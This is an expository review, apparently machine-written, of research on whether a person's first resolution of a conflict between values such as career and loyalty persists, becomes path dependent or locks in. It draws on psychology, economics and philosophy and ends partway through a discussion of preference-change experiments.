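# Does the First Resolution Last? Path Dependence and Lock-in When People Settle Conflicts Between Their Own Values

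## What it means to settle a conflict between one's own values

A person faces a value conflict when two things they care about favour different actions. Honesty and kindness conflict, for example, when a friend asks for an opinion on a bad manuscript. People routinely settle such conflicts, and psychologists, economists and political scientists have each partly studied whether the settlement shapes later decisions and how hard it is to undo. These questions now matter in practice because many people talk such decisions over with AI systems, sometimes before they have made up their own minds.

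Suppose an employer in another city offers a woman a better-paid, more senior job, but her partner wants to stay where they live. She cares about both her career and her partner, and no option fully satisfies both concerns. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment on how conversations with chatbots affect people's values, used a very similar dilemma adapted from a real request for advice on Reddit.

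### Values and their weights

Much of this research draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Wanting success is therefore a value, but wanting this particular job is not. Two of the original theory's ten values fit the job case closely: achievement, which is personal success through showing competence by social standards, and benevolence, which is care for the welfare of the people one sees often.

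Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement belongs to a group he calls self-enhancement, which is opposite self-transcendence, the group that includes benevolence. The boundaries between individual values are partly a matter of convention, because the theory treats the circle as continuous. The original version divided it into ten values, and the 2012 version divides it into nineteen.

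A value's weight is how much it counts against another value when the two conflict. Weights are relative, and the standard questionnaire reflects this. People read short portraits of someone with a given goal and rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 to 6. Researchers then subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, so someone who rates everything 5 and someone who rates everything 3 come out with the same priorities. After the subtraction, a rise in one value's rating lowers the others' scores, so a woman whose measured priorities have moved towards achievement may care about her partner as much as she did before.

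People are usually unaware of the weights they give their values. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that values enter awareness when an action has conflicting implications for different values that the person cherishes. He adds that people do pursue competing values, but through separate acts, serving one now and another later, or one at the office and another at home. So when the woman takes the job, she has not necessarily ranked ambition above love. She may mean to make it up to him next year. It is therefore an open question whether one settlement affects the next.

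Some trade-offs hardly need settling. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane imagine a person who is on the way to meet a friend for coffee and sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help breaks a promise, but nobody would agonise over it. They reserve the word "dilemma" for cases where there is a strong moral reason against every option and it is appropriate to feel torn. The job case is only partly moral, but it has the same structure. They also report a 2012 study by Krosch and colleagues, in which people found a choice harder the more they endorsed the values on the side they were about to reject. Evenly balanced conflicts matter most here because a small accident could decide the first resolution. Settling such a conflict does not make it vanish, and a person can still feel guilt or regret about a choice they think was right. The philosopher Bernard Williams called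 this moral residue.

### What a resolution leaves behind

A resolution is the way a person settles a value conflict. Suppose the woman turns the job down. That act can have up to four effects, and there is no reason to expect them to last equally long.

Settling a conflict produces at least a verdict, such as a decision to turn down this offer and stay. A verdict concerns one case, so once the offer lapses it no longer applies unless the same case comes back. Even then, the person may decide differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six different scenarios, and asked them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. In one scenario a fifth of the participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in another a tenth did.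 Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Where nearly everyone agreed, people repeated their usual choice about 99% of the time. Where opinion was divided, they did so 86 to 88% of the time in the larger of the two studies. These choices were about hypothetical strangers, and a verdict on one's own life is surely more stable. Still, people waver most on the kind of case that counts as a value conflict, even when nothing in the case has changed.

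Her weights may also change, so that her partner's wishes count for more against her career than they did before. Such a change would also affect other decisions, such as where they spend a holiday or what they do when his mother needs looking after. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which shifts over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. In their experiment, a conversation with a chatbot changed the active priorities, but the change had faded by the next task in a session that typically lasted half an hour. A shift in weights measured straight after a choice is therefore poor evidence of a lasting one.

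A third possibility is a rule, such as "we don't move for one person's career." A rule can outlast the weights that produced it, because its purpose is to avoid weighing the same values again. The nearest public analogue is legal precedent. According to *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006), the doctrine that past decisions should stand biases later judgments towards early ones without fixing them, and courts can and do overturn their own decisions. No court upholds a private rule, but a partner may well remember it and hold the person to it.

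Finally, the decision may leave her with a view of who she is, such as a person who puts people before work. This self-image applies to the widest range of later cases because it isn't limited to jobs or cities. It may also be the most awkward to give up, partly because of how others would see the change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite work by Kreps and colleagues in which observers judged leaders who abandoned a moral stance to be hypocritical and ineffective. She could keep the self-image for decades after forgetting why she refused the job, but whether self-images do outlast verdicts or rules is an empirical question. A study that measures only the verdict can't answer it.

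### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

Three years later, a second offer arrives from a different city. The first resolution could have "lasted" in at least three senses, which require increasingly strong evidence.

Persistence means that the resolution or its effects are still measurable after a delay. For example, she still says that staying was right, or still gives her partner's wishes the extra weight they gained. Path dependence means that a person decides the same later case differently because of how she happened to decide an earlier one. For example, she refuses the second offer but would have accepted it if some accident had led her to accept the first. Lock-in is path dependence that new reasons or experience can undo only with great difficulty, or not at all. She would be locked in if she still could not bring herself to reconsider after her partner said he would be glad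 to go and her present work had gone stale. Reversibility, the opposite of lock-in, is how easily she can reopen and change the resolution when she sees reason to.

An attitude can last without resisting change or influencing thought and behaviour. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that these three outcomes are separable and have different causes. An opinion can last for thirty years simply because nobody challenged it.

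Nor does path dependence imply that a life has taken a different course. Page writes a process with a history as

$$x_{t+1} = G_t(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far and $G_t$ turns that history into the next outcome, or into the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He then separates two ways for history to matter. It can affect the next outcome, or it can affect the long-run distribution of outcomes, and the first can happen without the second. His example is Early Stuart England, where men took turns in elected office: who served next depended on who had served before, yet over time each eligible man served about equally often. Couples do this too. If the rule is "your career this time, mine next time", then the second decision depends entirely on the first, and in the opposite direction, while over a lifetime it makes little difference who went first.

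The stronger idea comes largely from the study of institutions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that some courses of action can become almost impossible to reverse once they are under way. Part of the reason is that circumstances change in response to a choice, and this happens to individuals as well. Suppose the woman had accepted the first job, sold her flat and made new friends. If she later declined to move back, the cause might be a mortgage. That is path dependence, possibly even lock-in, but it comes from her circumstances, and her values may not have changed. The effects of circumstances and of values are easy to confuse in any record of what people did.

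### Why the same answer twice proves little

When a person decides two conflicts the same way, the first decision may have shaped the second, or she may have had the same values all along. The most common mistake in this area is to assume the first explanation. The economist James Heckman met the same problem in studying why people who have worked before are more likely to work again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), he calls the dependence true if an otherwise identical person without the earlier experience would behave differently now, and spurious if the earlier experience only indicates what kind of person this is.

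He explains the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red stands for the event, here taking the job. In one scheme, people have urns with different mixtures and put each ball back after drawing it. The urns never change, but someone who has drawn red before probably has an urn with a larger share of red balls. In another scheme, everyone starts with identical urns, and each red draw adds more red balls, which makes drawing red again more likely.

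Lasting differences between people can produce the same pattern of choices as an effect of the first choice on the second, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all people accept nine job offers in ten, the other half accept one in ten, and no decision affects another. Among those who accepted their first offer, 82% will accept the second, compared with 18% of those who refused the first. Now suppose instead that everyone is equally likely to accept or refuse the first offer, and that accepting it raises the chance of accepting the second to 82% while refusing it lowers that chance to 18%. The table of first and second choices is identical in both cases, so a researcher cannot use it to tell them apart.

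Heckman writes the problem as a regression:

$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d(i,t') + U(i,t)$$

Here $d(i,t)$ is 1 if person $i$ takes the option at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi(i)$ is that person's standing inclination, $U$ is chance, and $\delta$ is the effect of having taken the option before. People with strong inclinations also have long records of taking the option, so an analyst who leaves out $\phi(i)$ will overestimate $\delta$ and thus path dependence. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment affected current employment even after he allowed for such differences, but methods that handled the differences badly overstated the effect dramatically. Standing inclinations and past choices can therefore both help explain why people repeat a choice.

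The opposite error is to conclude from a changed answer that the first resolution had no effect. People's verdicts on close cases waver anyway, so only a comparison between groups can separate any such effect from ordinary variation.

### A test for lock-in

A study that could settle the matter would have four features.

1. Chance decides the first resolution.
2. A long delay follows.
3. The later case is a new one.
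4. Someone tries to reverse the effect.

Random assignment deals with Heckman's problem because it breaks the link between a person's inclination and their first choice. An experimenter can't make someone sincerely resolve a conflict in a particular direction, but can randomise something that tips a close choice, such as which option participants read about first. The experimenter can then compare everyone who got one version with everyone who got the other. Comparing participants by what they chose would mix in the effect of their earlier inclinations.

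How long to wait before testing for a lasting effect depends on what might last. Half an hour was enough for the priorities in the chatbot experiment to drift back, but testing a claim about self-image takes months or years. The new case matters because a person who faces the same question again may just remember the earlier answer or want to look consistent. If the first conflict was about a job, the later one might be about a parent who needs care, again setting ambition against loyalty. A difference in how people settle the later conflict would suggest that something more general than the first verdict had lasted.

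Without the fourth feature, a study can establish path dependence at most. To test for lock-in, researchers should give both groups the same good reason to reconsider, or the same experience of the option not chosen, and then see whether the gap between the groups closes. If it closes quickly, the first resolution mattered but was still reversible. If it stays open when people who had never settled the matter would have shifted, lock-in is the better description.

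Readers can use these four features to judge laboratory choices, surveys that follow people for decades, deliberative polls (in which a random sample of citizens answers questions before and after balanced discussion) and experiments with AI systems. The features are hard to combine with realism, because experimenters can randomise small decisions but can't ethically randomise decisions about careers and marriages, which are the most likely to lock people in.

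### Two kinds of formative moment

If first resolutions shape later ones, the effect should be strongest when a person's values on the matter are still unsettled. Such a time is a formative moment, a term that covers two different things.

Erber, Hodges and Wilson quote the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1935 remark that attitudes fixed in childhood or youth often persist through life. On this view, adolescents and young adults are more impressionable than older people. Testing this claim requires evidence from people of many ages.

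The other is a first encounter with a problem, which can come at any age. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. As they do so, they look for cues in a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. A woman of fifty may have been sure for decades that she values both her work and her marriage, yet not know how to trade one against the other because she has never been asked to move for work.

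First encounters could also affect later choices without changing the weight a person gives each value. Hoeffler, Ariely and West (2006), in *Path dependent preferences*, found across four studies that people whose early experiences were favourable searched less, tried a narrower range of alternatives and developed their preferences less. If the woman stays and the year turns out well, she may never learn what she would have thought of the other city. Telling her about it might be enough to make her reconsider. That is a much milder condition than lock-in, but an observer couldn't tell the two apart until someone told her.

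## Theories of why a first resolution would last or fade

A first resolution might last because the person doesn't know the alternative. Several theories in psychology and philosophy suggest other reasons, such as that settling the conflict changes how a person sees the options, what they believe about themselves or what they have reason to do. None of these theories specifies how many weeks or years a resolution would last, so their implications for duration are mostly inferred from the mechanisms they propose.

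### Revaluing the options

The best-known theory is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. People feel discomfort when two of their thoughts clash, and a hard choice nearly always causes a clash because the rejected option had real attractions. The woman has turned down more money and a better title. She can't easily undo that, so she revalues the options. The job starts to look like endless travel and office politics, and life at home looks better than it did. Evenly balanced conflicts should produce the most revaluation because they leave the most to explain away.

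Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, describe how later researchers tied the theory more closely to the self. Elliot Aronson argued that its predictions are clearest when people have acted against their view of themselves as consistent, competent and moral. Others stressed free choice, public commitment and foreseeable or irreversible consequences. By these criteria, the woman should revalue more if she decided freely, told her friends and knows the employer has filled the post than if she could still accept the job.

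Once revaluation has removed the discomfort, nothing pushes her opinion of that job in either direction, so she might think poorly of it for years if nobody brings it up. But she has revalued only one job in one city, and she has had no reason to play down the attractions of a different offer. Dissonance is therefore a better reason to expect persistence than to expect path dependence, unless she eased her discomfort by deciding that careers matter less than she had thought. In Festinger's theory, revaluing careers would reduce the discomfort as well as revaluing the job would.

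Festinger also held that this revaluation starts only after the decision, and that people weigh the options impartially until then. Simon and Holyoak disagree. They treat a decision as a problem of constraint satisfaction, in which considerations and verdict adjust to each other until they fit. In their models, each consideration and each possible verdict is a point in a network, and its activation represents how strongly the person holds it. Positive links join points that go together, such as "he needs me here" and "stay", while negative links join rivals, such as "stay" and "go". Activation spreads along the links in both directions. If "stay" becomes slightly more active than "go", it strengthens the considerations in its favour, which strengthen it in return, and together they suppress the case for going. A nearly even conflict ends up looking one-sided, and a slight early influence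 can decide which side wins. The resulting change in how a person rates the considerations is called a coherence shift.

To test this, Simon, Holyoak and their colleagues had students judge a libel case. A software company called Quest was suing an investor, Jack Smith, for posting a negative message about it on an internet bulletin board shortly before the company went bankrupt. The case involved six disputed points, including whether the message had caused the collapse and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not. The students had earlier rated the same points, presented as unrelated questions, on a scale from −5 to 5.

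In the initial experiment, 26 students found for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence in the top two levels of a five-point scale. Before they read the case, their opinions on the six points were largely unrelated, and only two of the 21 correlations among those opinions and the eventual verdict were significantly positive. After the verdict, 20 of the 21 were significantly positive. The students' views on all six points had moved towards the side they chose, so they had not just found one argument decisive.

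Some students also rated the arguments before giving a final verdict, while they believed they were waiting for another judge's ruling, and most of the shift had already happened by then. The researchers had first asked these students which way they were leaning, and that question itself could have committed them. A follow-up therefore collected the ratings before asking it, and the shift still appeared, even when students were only memorising the case or preparing to explain it to someone. These results count against Festinger's claim that people are impartial before they choose, but they do not rule out more revaluation afterwards.

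A further experiment bears directly on path dependence. Some students read that Smith had a record of constructive criticism, and others that he had a record of libelling companies. This description influenced the verdict and also opinions on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, although Smith's character has no bearing on that question. The students then judged an unrelated dispute over staff bonuses at an internet company, in which one question was whether the firm was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. The earlier shift in opinion carried over to this case and affected the verdict. It even affected opinions on whether the staff deserved credit for the profits, which had not come up in the Quest case. So a detail that the experimenters controlled in one case changed how people decided another. Simon and Holyoak do not report a long delay between the cases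 or an attempt to reverse the effect.

The theory does not specify how long a coherence shift should last. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe a process in which the structure stabilises once its elements fit together, and the forces that reshaped it recede. In their account, a person's background knowledge and preferences set the starting levels for each new problem. If the woman's revised opinions have become part of that background, she enters her next conflict already leaning towards one side. If they belonged only to the problem she was solving, she starts again from her old values. Only measurements of how fast the shifts decay can show which of these happens.

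### Inferring values from a choice

Daryl Bem, another psychologist, explained the dissonance findings without assuming that people feel discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people with a weak or unclear sense of what they want infer their attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. The woman notices that she turned down a promotion to stay with her partner, and concludes that she must care more about people than about work.

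This effect should be greatest the first time she faces a problem, when she has little other evidence about her values. It should also depend on why she thinks she acted. If her partner had threatened to leave, she would attribute refusing the job more to the threat than to her values. Bem's theory and the network model differ in a way researchers could test, since the considerations in a network can shift before she has any action to interpret.

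If she infers her values from her conduct, her later conduct is evidence too. Eagerly accepting one promotion would count against the first inference, and after ten more decisions the original would be one of eleven pieces of evidence. The first resolution could still last if the self-image it created guided the later decisions. Each of them would then seem to confirm that self-image, and she would have no independent evidence that it was wrong.

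### Precedents and rules

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a decision can create the weights it seems to rest on. He suggested that reasons often come without precise weights and that a person who chooses freely assigns them while deciding, although people usually suppose that they discover the weights and then act on the weightier reasons. *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout for a university course on the book, explains that this freedom has limits. A person cannot choose whether something is a reason at all, and the weights are only precise enough to put some options ahead of others.

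The new weights then serve as a precedent that can be revised, as a court's can. When a second offer arrives, the woman would start from the weights she gave career and loyalty the first time and would need a reason to change them.

Such a choice seems arbitrary. Nozick's answer was that a decision can support itself. In choosing to stay, she may adopt a general principle of putting people first, and under that principle loyalty deserves the weight she has just given it. But according to the handout, conflicting decisions could support themselves in the same way. Had she gone, she could have justified that by a principle of making the most of her talents. Nozick himself eventually rejected the account. Even so, it describes an important possibility, that two people who are alike until they choose could set opposite precedents and keep to them without either making a mistake.

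People may not treat their own past decisions as precedents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, individuals, unlike courts, often just try to get the present question right. When shown that a decision is inconsistent with an earlier one, they may reconsider it, but they may equally conclude that the earlier one was wrong. Experiments could test this generalisation about human behaviour.

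A past decision can also constrain a person without changing any weights. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a decision gives someone an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Because the woman has decided, she does not reconsider the salary when the recruiter calls again with the same offer. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) develops this idea to explain how decisions can have authority over a person's later conduct while respecting her autonomy. Such a resolution lasts as long as she keeps the question closed. If she reopens it, she may find the conflict as evenly balanced as before.

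In discussing personal rules, Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, draws on the psychologist George Ainslie's theory of how people resist temptation. People care less about rewards the further off they are, and Ainslie argues that this discount can be steep enough near the present to reverse a preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. A reward of 10 in eight days is now worth 1.11, and a reward of 6 in five days is worth 1.00, so a person plans to wait for the larger one. Five days later, the smaller reward is available and worth 6, while the larger is three days off and worth 2.5, so the person takes the smaller one and probably regrets it.

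A rule can prevent this. Suppose the woman stays in her present job and resolves to leave the office by six each evening. On any given evening, an unfinished report may seem more important than one dinner at home. But under the rule she is no longer deciding about one dinner, because, as Nozick puts it, "this act now stands for the whole class". If she stays late tonight, she has no reason to think tomorrow will be different, so she has to weigh the report against all the evenings she would lose.

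Nozick argues that breaking a rule is evidence that a person was already likely to break it again, and that it also makes her more likely to do so. Heckman, writing about another setting, calls the first spurious dependence and the second true dependence. In Nozick's account, breaking the rule removes a barrier, and her discouragement at having failed may make her try less hard next time. If she had no rule, he expects a single act to have at most a minor effect, through ordinary reinforcement. The same first resolution could therefore matter much more to someone who turned it into a rule.

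A rule need not weaken with time. Each evening she keeps it adds to the effort she has invested, which on Nozick's account gives her more to lose by breaking it. One exception can then do great damage, and may even shake her confidence that she can keep other rules. She can limit the damage if she has a distinction she expects to respect in future, such as allowing exceptions only in the week of the annual audit. Nozick adds that a person can avoid the loss that comes with breaking a principle by dropping it, though she then faces the problem it was meant to solve. Reconsidering the rule on a quiet Sunday is therefore different from giving in on a Tuesday evening, though a record of her working hours might not show which she had done.

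### When reasons do not rank the options

Raz and the philosopher Ruth Chang both deny that one of two options must be better. If neither of the woman's options was better, persisting with her first choice would not trap her in a mistake. Raz thinks reasons can make two options eligible, meaning worth choosing, without ranking them, because the options are incomparable. Chang thinks such options can usually be compared but are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

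In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better than the other. Suppose someone judges that neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Yet the person may reasonably find that the higher salary doesn't settle the choice, which means the careers were not equal.

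Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, and argues only that ignorance need not be what makes the choice hard. The argument uses cases in which the person's own judgement settles whether one option is better. Someone may find that neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastes better to her at the moment, and that whipped cream makes the pie nicer, but still not nicer than the sorbet. The example works well for desserts, but careers unfold over decades and involve many facts that nobody knows in advance. A sceptic could therefore still say that one career is better and that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing which.

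If the options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them. Chang (2013) argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that committing means willing a consideration to be a reason, much as someone might stipulate what a new word means. By committing to her partner, the woman gives herself a new reason to stay. If she later refuses a similar offer, she may be acting on that reason, so her consistency need not be a bias.

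She might instead have drifted. Chang describes people who become lawyers because it is the safest path or will please their parents, without committing to anything the career offers. Drifting is also rational when the options are on a par, but it creates no new reason. Two women could therefore turn down the same job, one by committing and the other by drifting, and only the first would have a new reason to turn down the next.

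The reason lasts only while the commitment does, and she can withdraw the commitment at will, even a moment later. Leaving is hard usually because of what has followed from the commitment, above all the other person's reasonable expectations. Chang also holds that such reasons can settle a choice when a person's other reasons do not, but cannot overturn the answer when those other reasons favour one side. If the partner's wishes clearly matter more in the second case, an earlier commitment to career may narrow the gap but can't reverse it.

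### How much of the change must survive

A small model shows why duration matters so much. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let $w$ be the weight a person gives to career, so that loyalty gets $1-w$. At the start $w = 0.5$. Choosing career moves it to 0.6, and choosing loyalty moves it to 0.4. By the next decision, only a fraction $r$ of that shift remains:

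$$w = 0.5 + 0.1r \ \text{(after career)} \qquad w = 0.5 - 0.1r \ \text{(after loyalty)}$$

In the next case, career has a merit of 0.45 and loyalty 0.55. The person multiplies each merit by its weight and picks the value with the larger product. Career wins if $0.45w > 0.55(1-w)$, which simplifies to $w > 0.55$. Someone who first chose loyalty has a career weight $w$ no higher than 0.5 and will choose loyalty again. Someone who first chose career will repeat that choice only if $0.5 + 0.1r > 0.55$, or $r > 0.5$.

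| Retention $r$ | First choice | Weight on career | Career score | Loyalty score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Career | 0.58 | 0.261 | 0.231 | Career |
| 0.8 | Loyalty | 0.42 | 0.189 | 0.319 | Loyalty |
| 0.1 | Career | 0.51 | 0.2295 | 0.2695 | Loyalty |
| 0.1 | Loyalty | 0.49 | 0.2205 | 0.2805 | Loyalty |

The first choice moves the weight by the same amount in every row, so a researcher who measured the weight right afterwards would see no difference between people with high and low retention. But the two histories lead to different decisions when $r$ is 0.8 and to the same decision when $r$ is 0.1.

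The difference grows if the second choice shifts the weight by another 0.1 and the same fraction of the total shift survives. With $r$ at 0.8, the weights at the third decision are 0.644 and 0.356, further apart than before. With $r$ at 0.1, they are 0.491 and 0.489, and the effect of the first choice has almost disappeared.

The theories imply different values of $r$. If a coherence shift applies only to the problem at hand, $r$ is close to zero. A personal rule could keep $r$ near one until an exception sharply lowers it. $r$ also depends on the delay. If a shift halves every month, $r$ is 0.5 after one month and 0.125 after three, so a first choice could change the answer to an offer made within the month but not to a later one.

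Experiments that randomise a nudge towards one first choice can estimate $r$. Its value is the gap in average weight between the two groups after a delay, divided by the gap straight after the choice. Suppose the nudge leads 80% of one group and 20% of the other to choose career. The average weights are then 0.56 and 0.44, a gap of 0.12. If the gap is 0.024 a month later, $r$ over that month is 0.2. The method works even if some people don't follow the nudge, because they reduce both gaps by the same proportion.

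High retention can occur without lock-in, because a change in the merits of a case can still reverse the choice. The woman who first chose loyalty has a weight of 0.42 on career and 0.58 on loyalty. If her partner now says he would be glad to move, the merit of loyalty in this case might fall to 0.3 and that of career rise to 0.7. Career then scores 0.294 (0.42 × 0.7) against 0.174 for loyalty (0.58 × 0.3), so she takes the job.

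## Laboratory choices between evenly matched options

Psychologists have measured experimentally how much of a shift survives a delay, but mostly for small choices that take seconds. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the objects again. Psychologists call this procedure the free-choice paradigm. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen object and fall for the rejected one. The spread is how much the gap between the two ratings grows in favour of the chosen option. If people like the chosen option more, or its rival less, because they chose it, the spread is a choice-induced preference change.

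The options in these experiments are almost evenly matched, as in the job case, though choosing a toaster is very different from choosing a career. The experimenter also has a record of what the person thought beforehand, which most observers of real decisions lack.

### How noisy ratings can look like a change

For half a century most psychologists took the spread as evidence that choosing changes what people like. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that a spread would appear even if nobody's liking changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives the experimenter extra information about what the person preferred from the start.

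Suppose someone's true liking is 60 out of 100 for Lisbon and 50 for Prague, and neither ever changes. Each time she rates a city, her rating is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. Four pairs of first ratings are equally likely. Her second ratings contain new errors, independent of the first, so on average she rates Lisbon 10 points above Prague the second time, whatever her first ratings were.

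| First rating of Lisbon | First rating of Prague | First gap | Average second gap | Apparent spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | 45 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 55 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 55 | 55 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The changes cancel out across all four rows. But the experimenter wants evenly matched options and so uses only the last row, where the person by chance underrated Lisbon and overrated Prague. The person picks Lisbon, which she already liked better. When she rates the cities again, Lisbon rises by 5 points on average and Prague falls by 5, although choosing did not change her preferences. This is a small-scale example of Heckman's spurious dependence, because the choice only reflects a preference she already had.

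Chen and Risen also proposed a remedy, which *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains. A control group rates everything twice and chooses only afterwards. The late choice still reveals which option each person preferred, but it can't have influenced the earlier ratings, so any spread in this group is an artefact. If people who chose between the two ratings showed a spread of 13 points and the control group showed 10, choosing would account for the remaining 3 points.

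Chen and Risen found little when they made this comparison themselves. Their first experiment showed no difference between the groups and their second showed a borderline one (p = 0.06), according to *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012). Later work has largely settled the matter. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was d = 0.40 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias could explain it.

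The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that about 66% of people who made a choice show a larger spread than the average person would without one. Choosing therefore changes liking moderately on average, but many individuals would not show the change at all.

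A stricter test gives people no basis for preferring either option in the first choice. The choice then reveals nothing about them, so any later difference must come from having chosen. Coppin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people only believed they were choosing, and still came to prefer the option they thought they had picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports that arbitrary choices between faces also affected liking. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, found no such effect in a large, preregistered online experiment. Their participants chose between lotteries that paid real money, and the design in effect randomised the first choice.

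The lottery result is evidence against the idea that merely picking something makes people want it. It is less relevant to value conflicts, because the first choices were designed to be uninformative. A person with no basis for choosing does not have to weigh a safe sum against the chance of a larger one, so she has no trade-off to settle and no need to explain away the attractions of the option she rejected. People also have less room to reappraise a lottery with stated odds and prizes than a city or a face.

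### Fifteen minutes or three years

The pooled figure of 0.40 doesn't show how long the change lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) knew of only one earlier experiment on choice that had looked for the change more than a short time after the decision. Their own experiment had by far the longest delay. Students at University College London rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 for how happy they would be to go there the following year. They then made hypothetical choices between pairs of destinations, and in 70% of the pairs they had rated both places equally. They rated all 80 again a few minutes after choosing and once more after 2.5 to 3 years.

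After these difficult choices, ratings of the chosen places rose, and they were still higher about three years later. Ratings of the rejected places did not fall significantly at either point. In a control group, a computer chose at random, which had no effect on what people liked. Members of this group made their own choices only at the end, which provided the comparison Chen and Risen had asked for. The places they chose had already risen in their earlier ratings, so part of the shift reflected existing preferences, but the rise was smaller than in the group that had chosen at the start.

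The weakness is the number of people. Of the 39 students in the first phase, 18 came back, nine in each group.

Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and their colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a task much closer to the woman's dilemma. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and looking for work in marketing. The students rated job features, such as a cubicle or a short commute, from −5 to 5. They then chose between jobs at two department store chains. One paid $800 above the industry average and offered more holiday, but came with a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The other had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 below average and offered very little holiday.

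The students' ratings of the features moved to support the offer they chose, a coherence shift like the one these researchers had found in the libel case. The average rating in favour of each student's chosen offer rose from 0.41 before the students saw the offers to 0.95 just after they chose. A week later it was 0.10, so none of the shift remained.

A second experiment, with 82 students, tested a much shorter delay and added another pair of jobs. In the new pair, one employer was in a pleasant part of town and two of the student's best friends worked there, but it would not consider her for promotion for 18 months. The other considered people for promotion after six months and trained them in Chicago, but it was in an industrial area and she would know nobody there. This is about as close as the laboratory work comes to a choice between career and personal ties. The score in favour of the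 chosen job rose from 0.84 to 1.56, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later.

The shifts were gone within 15 minutes in only three of the four groups of choosers. Students who had picked the better-paying store chain kept most of their shift. They were the majority, so the average for that pair of jobs, which had risen from 0.24 to 0.97, was still 0.90 at the retest. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation, but they suggest that giving up an office and a short commute for money may have required more self-conscious thought.

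The weight people gave each consideration is even more relevant to value conflicts than how much they liked each feature. The 28 students in the week-long experiment also rated the importance of pay, holiday, commute and office from 0 to 8. Before the choice, the considerations favouring the job they later chose and those against it both averaged 5.7. Just after the choice, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, a gap of 0.41. About three-tenths of the gap therefore remained, although with so few people a gap that small could easily be chance.

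*The Elasticity of Preferences* (Simon and Spiller, 2016) extended the delay to six to eight weeks and had participants make the same choice twice. By the second occasion, their ratings had returned to near the original levels. The ratings then shifted again to support whichever option they chose this time, so people who changed their minds had little left of the first choice's effect to overcome. The pattern was similar when the experimenters made one option more attractive, which comes close to letting chance decide a first resolution. This is the best evidence against lasting path dependence in the weights people use, at least for imagined choices.

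While a shift lasts, people tend not to notice it. Simon and Read report that participants trying to recall their original ratings gave figures close to their current, shifted ones, even when Simon and Spiller paid them for accuracy. In *Positive Illusions*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) followed graduating students through year-long job searches and found a similar illusion of consistency. People who believe they have always held their current view see no reason to check whether making the choice changed it.

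Two further sets of experiments fall between these extremes. Coppin and colleagues had students in Geneva smell and rate odours, choose between pairs they had rated almost equally, and rate the odours again the same day and a week later. In experiments with 41 and 35 people, the spread after a week was statistically indistinguishable from the spread on the first day. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured liking before, during and after the choice. They recruited 178 people online to rate 100 snacks on a 100-point scale and choose one from each of 50 pairs. Two-thirds of them also rated both snacks in each pair on sliders while choosing.

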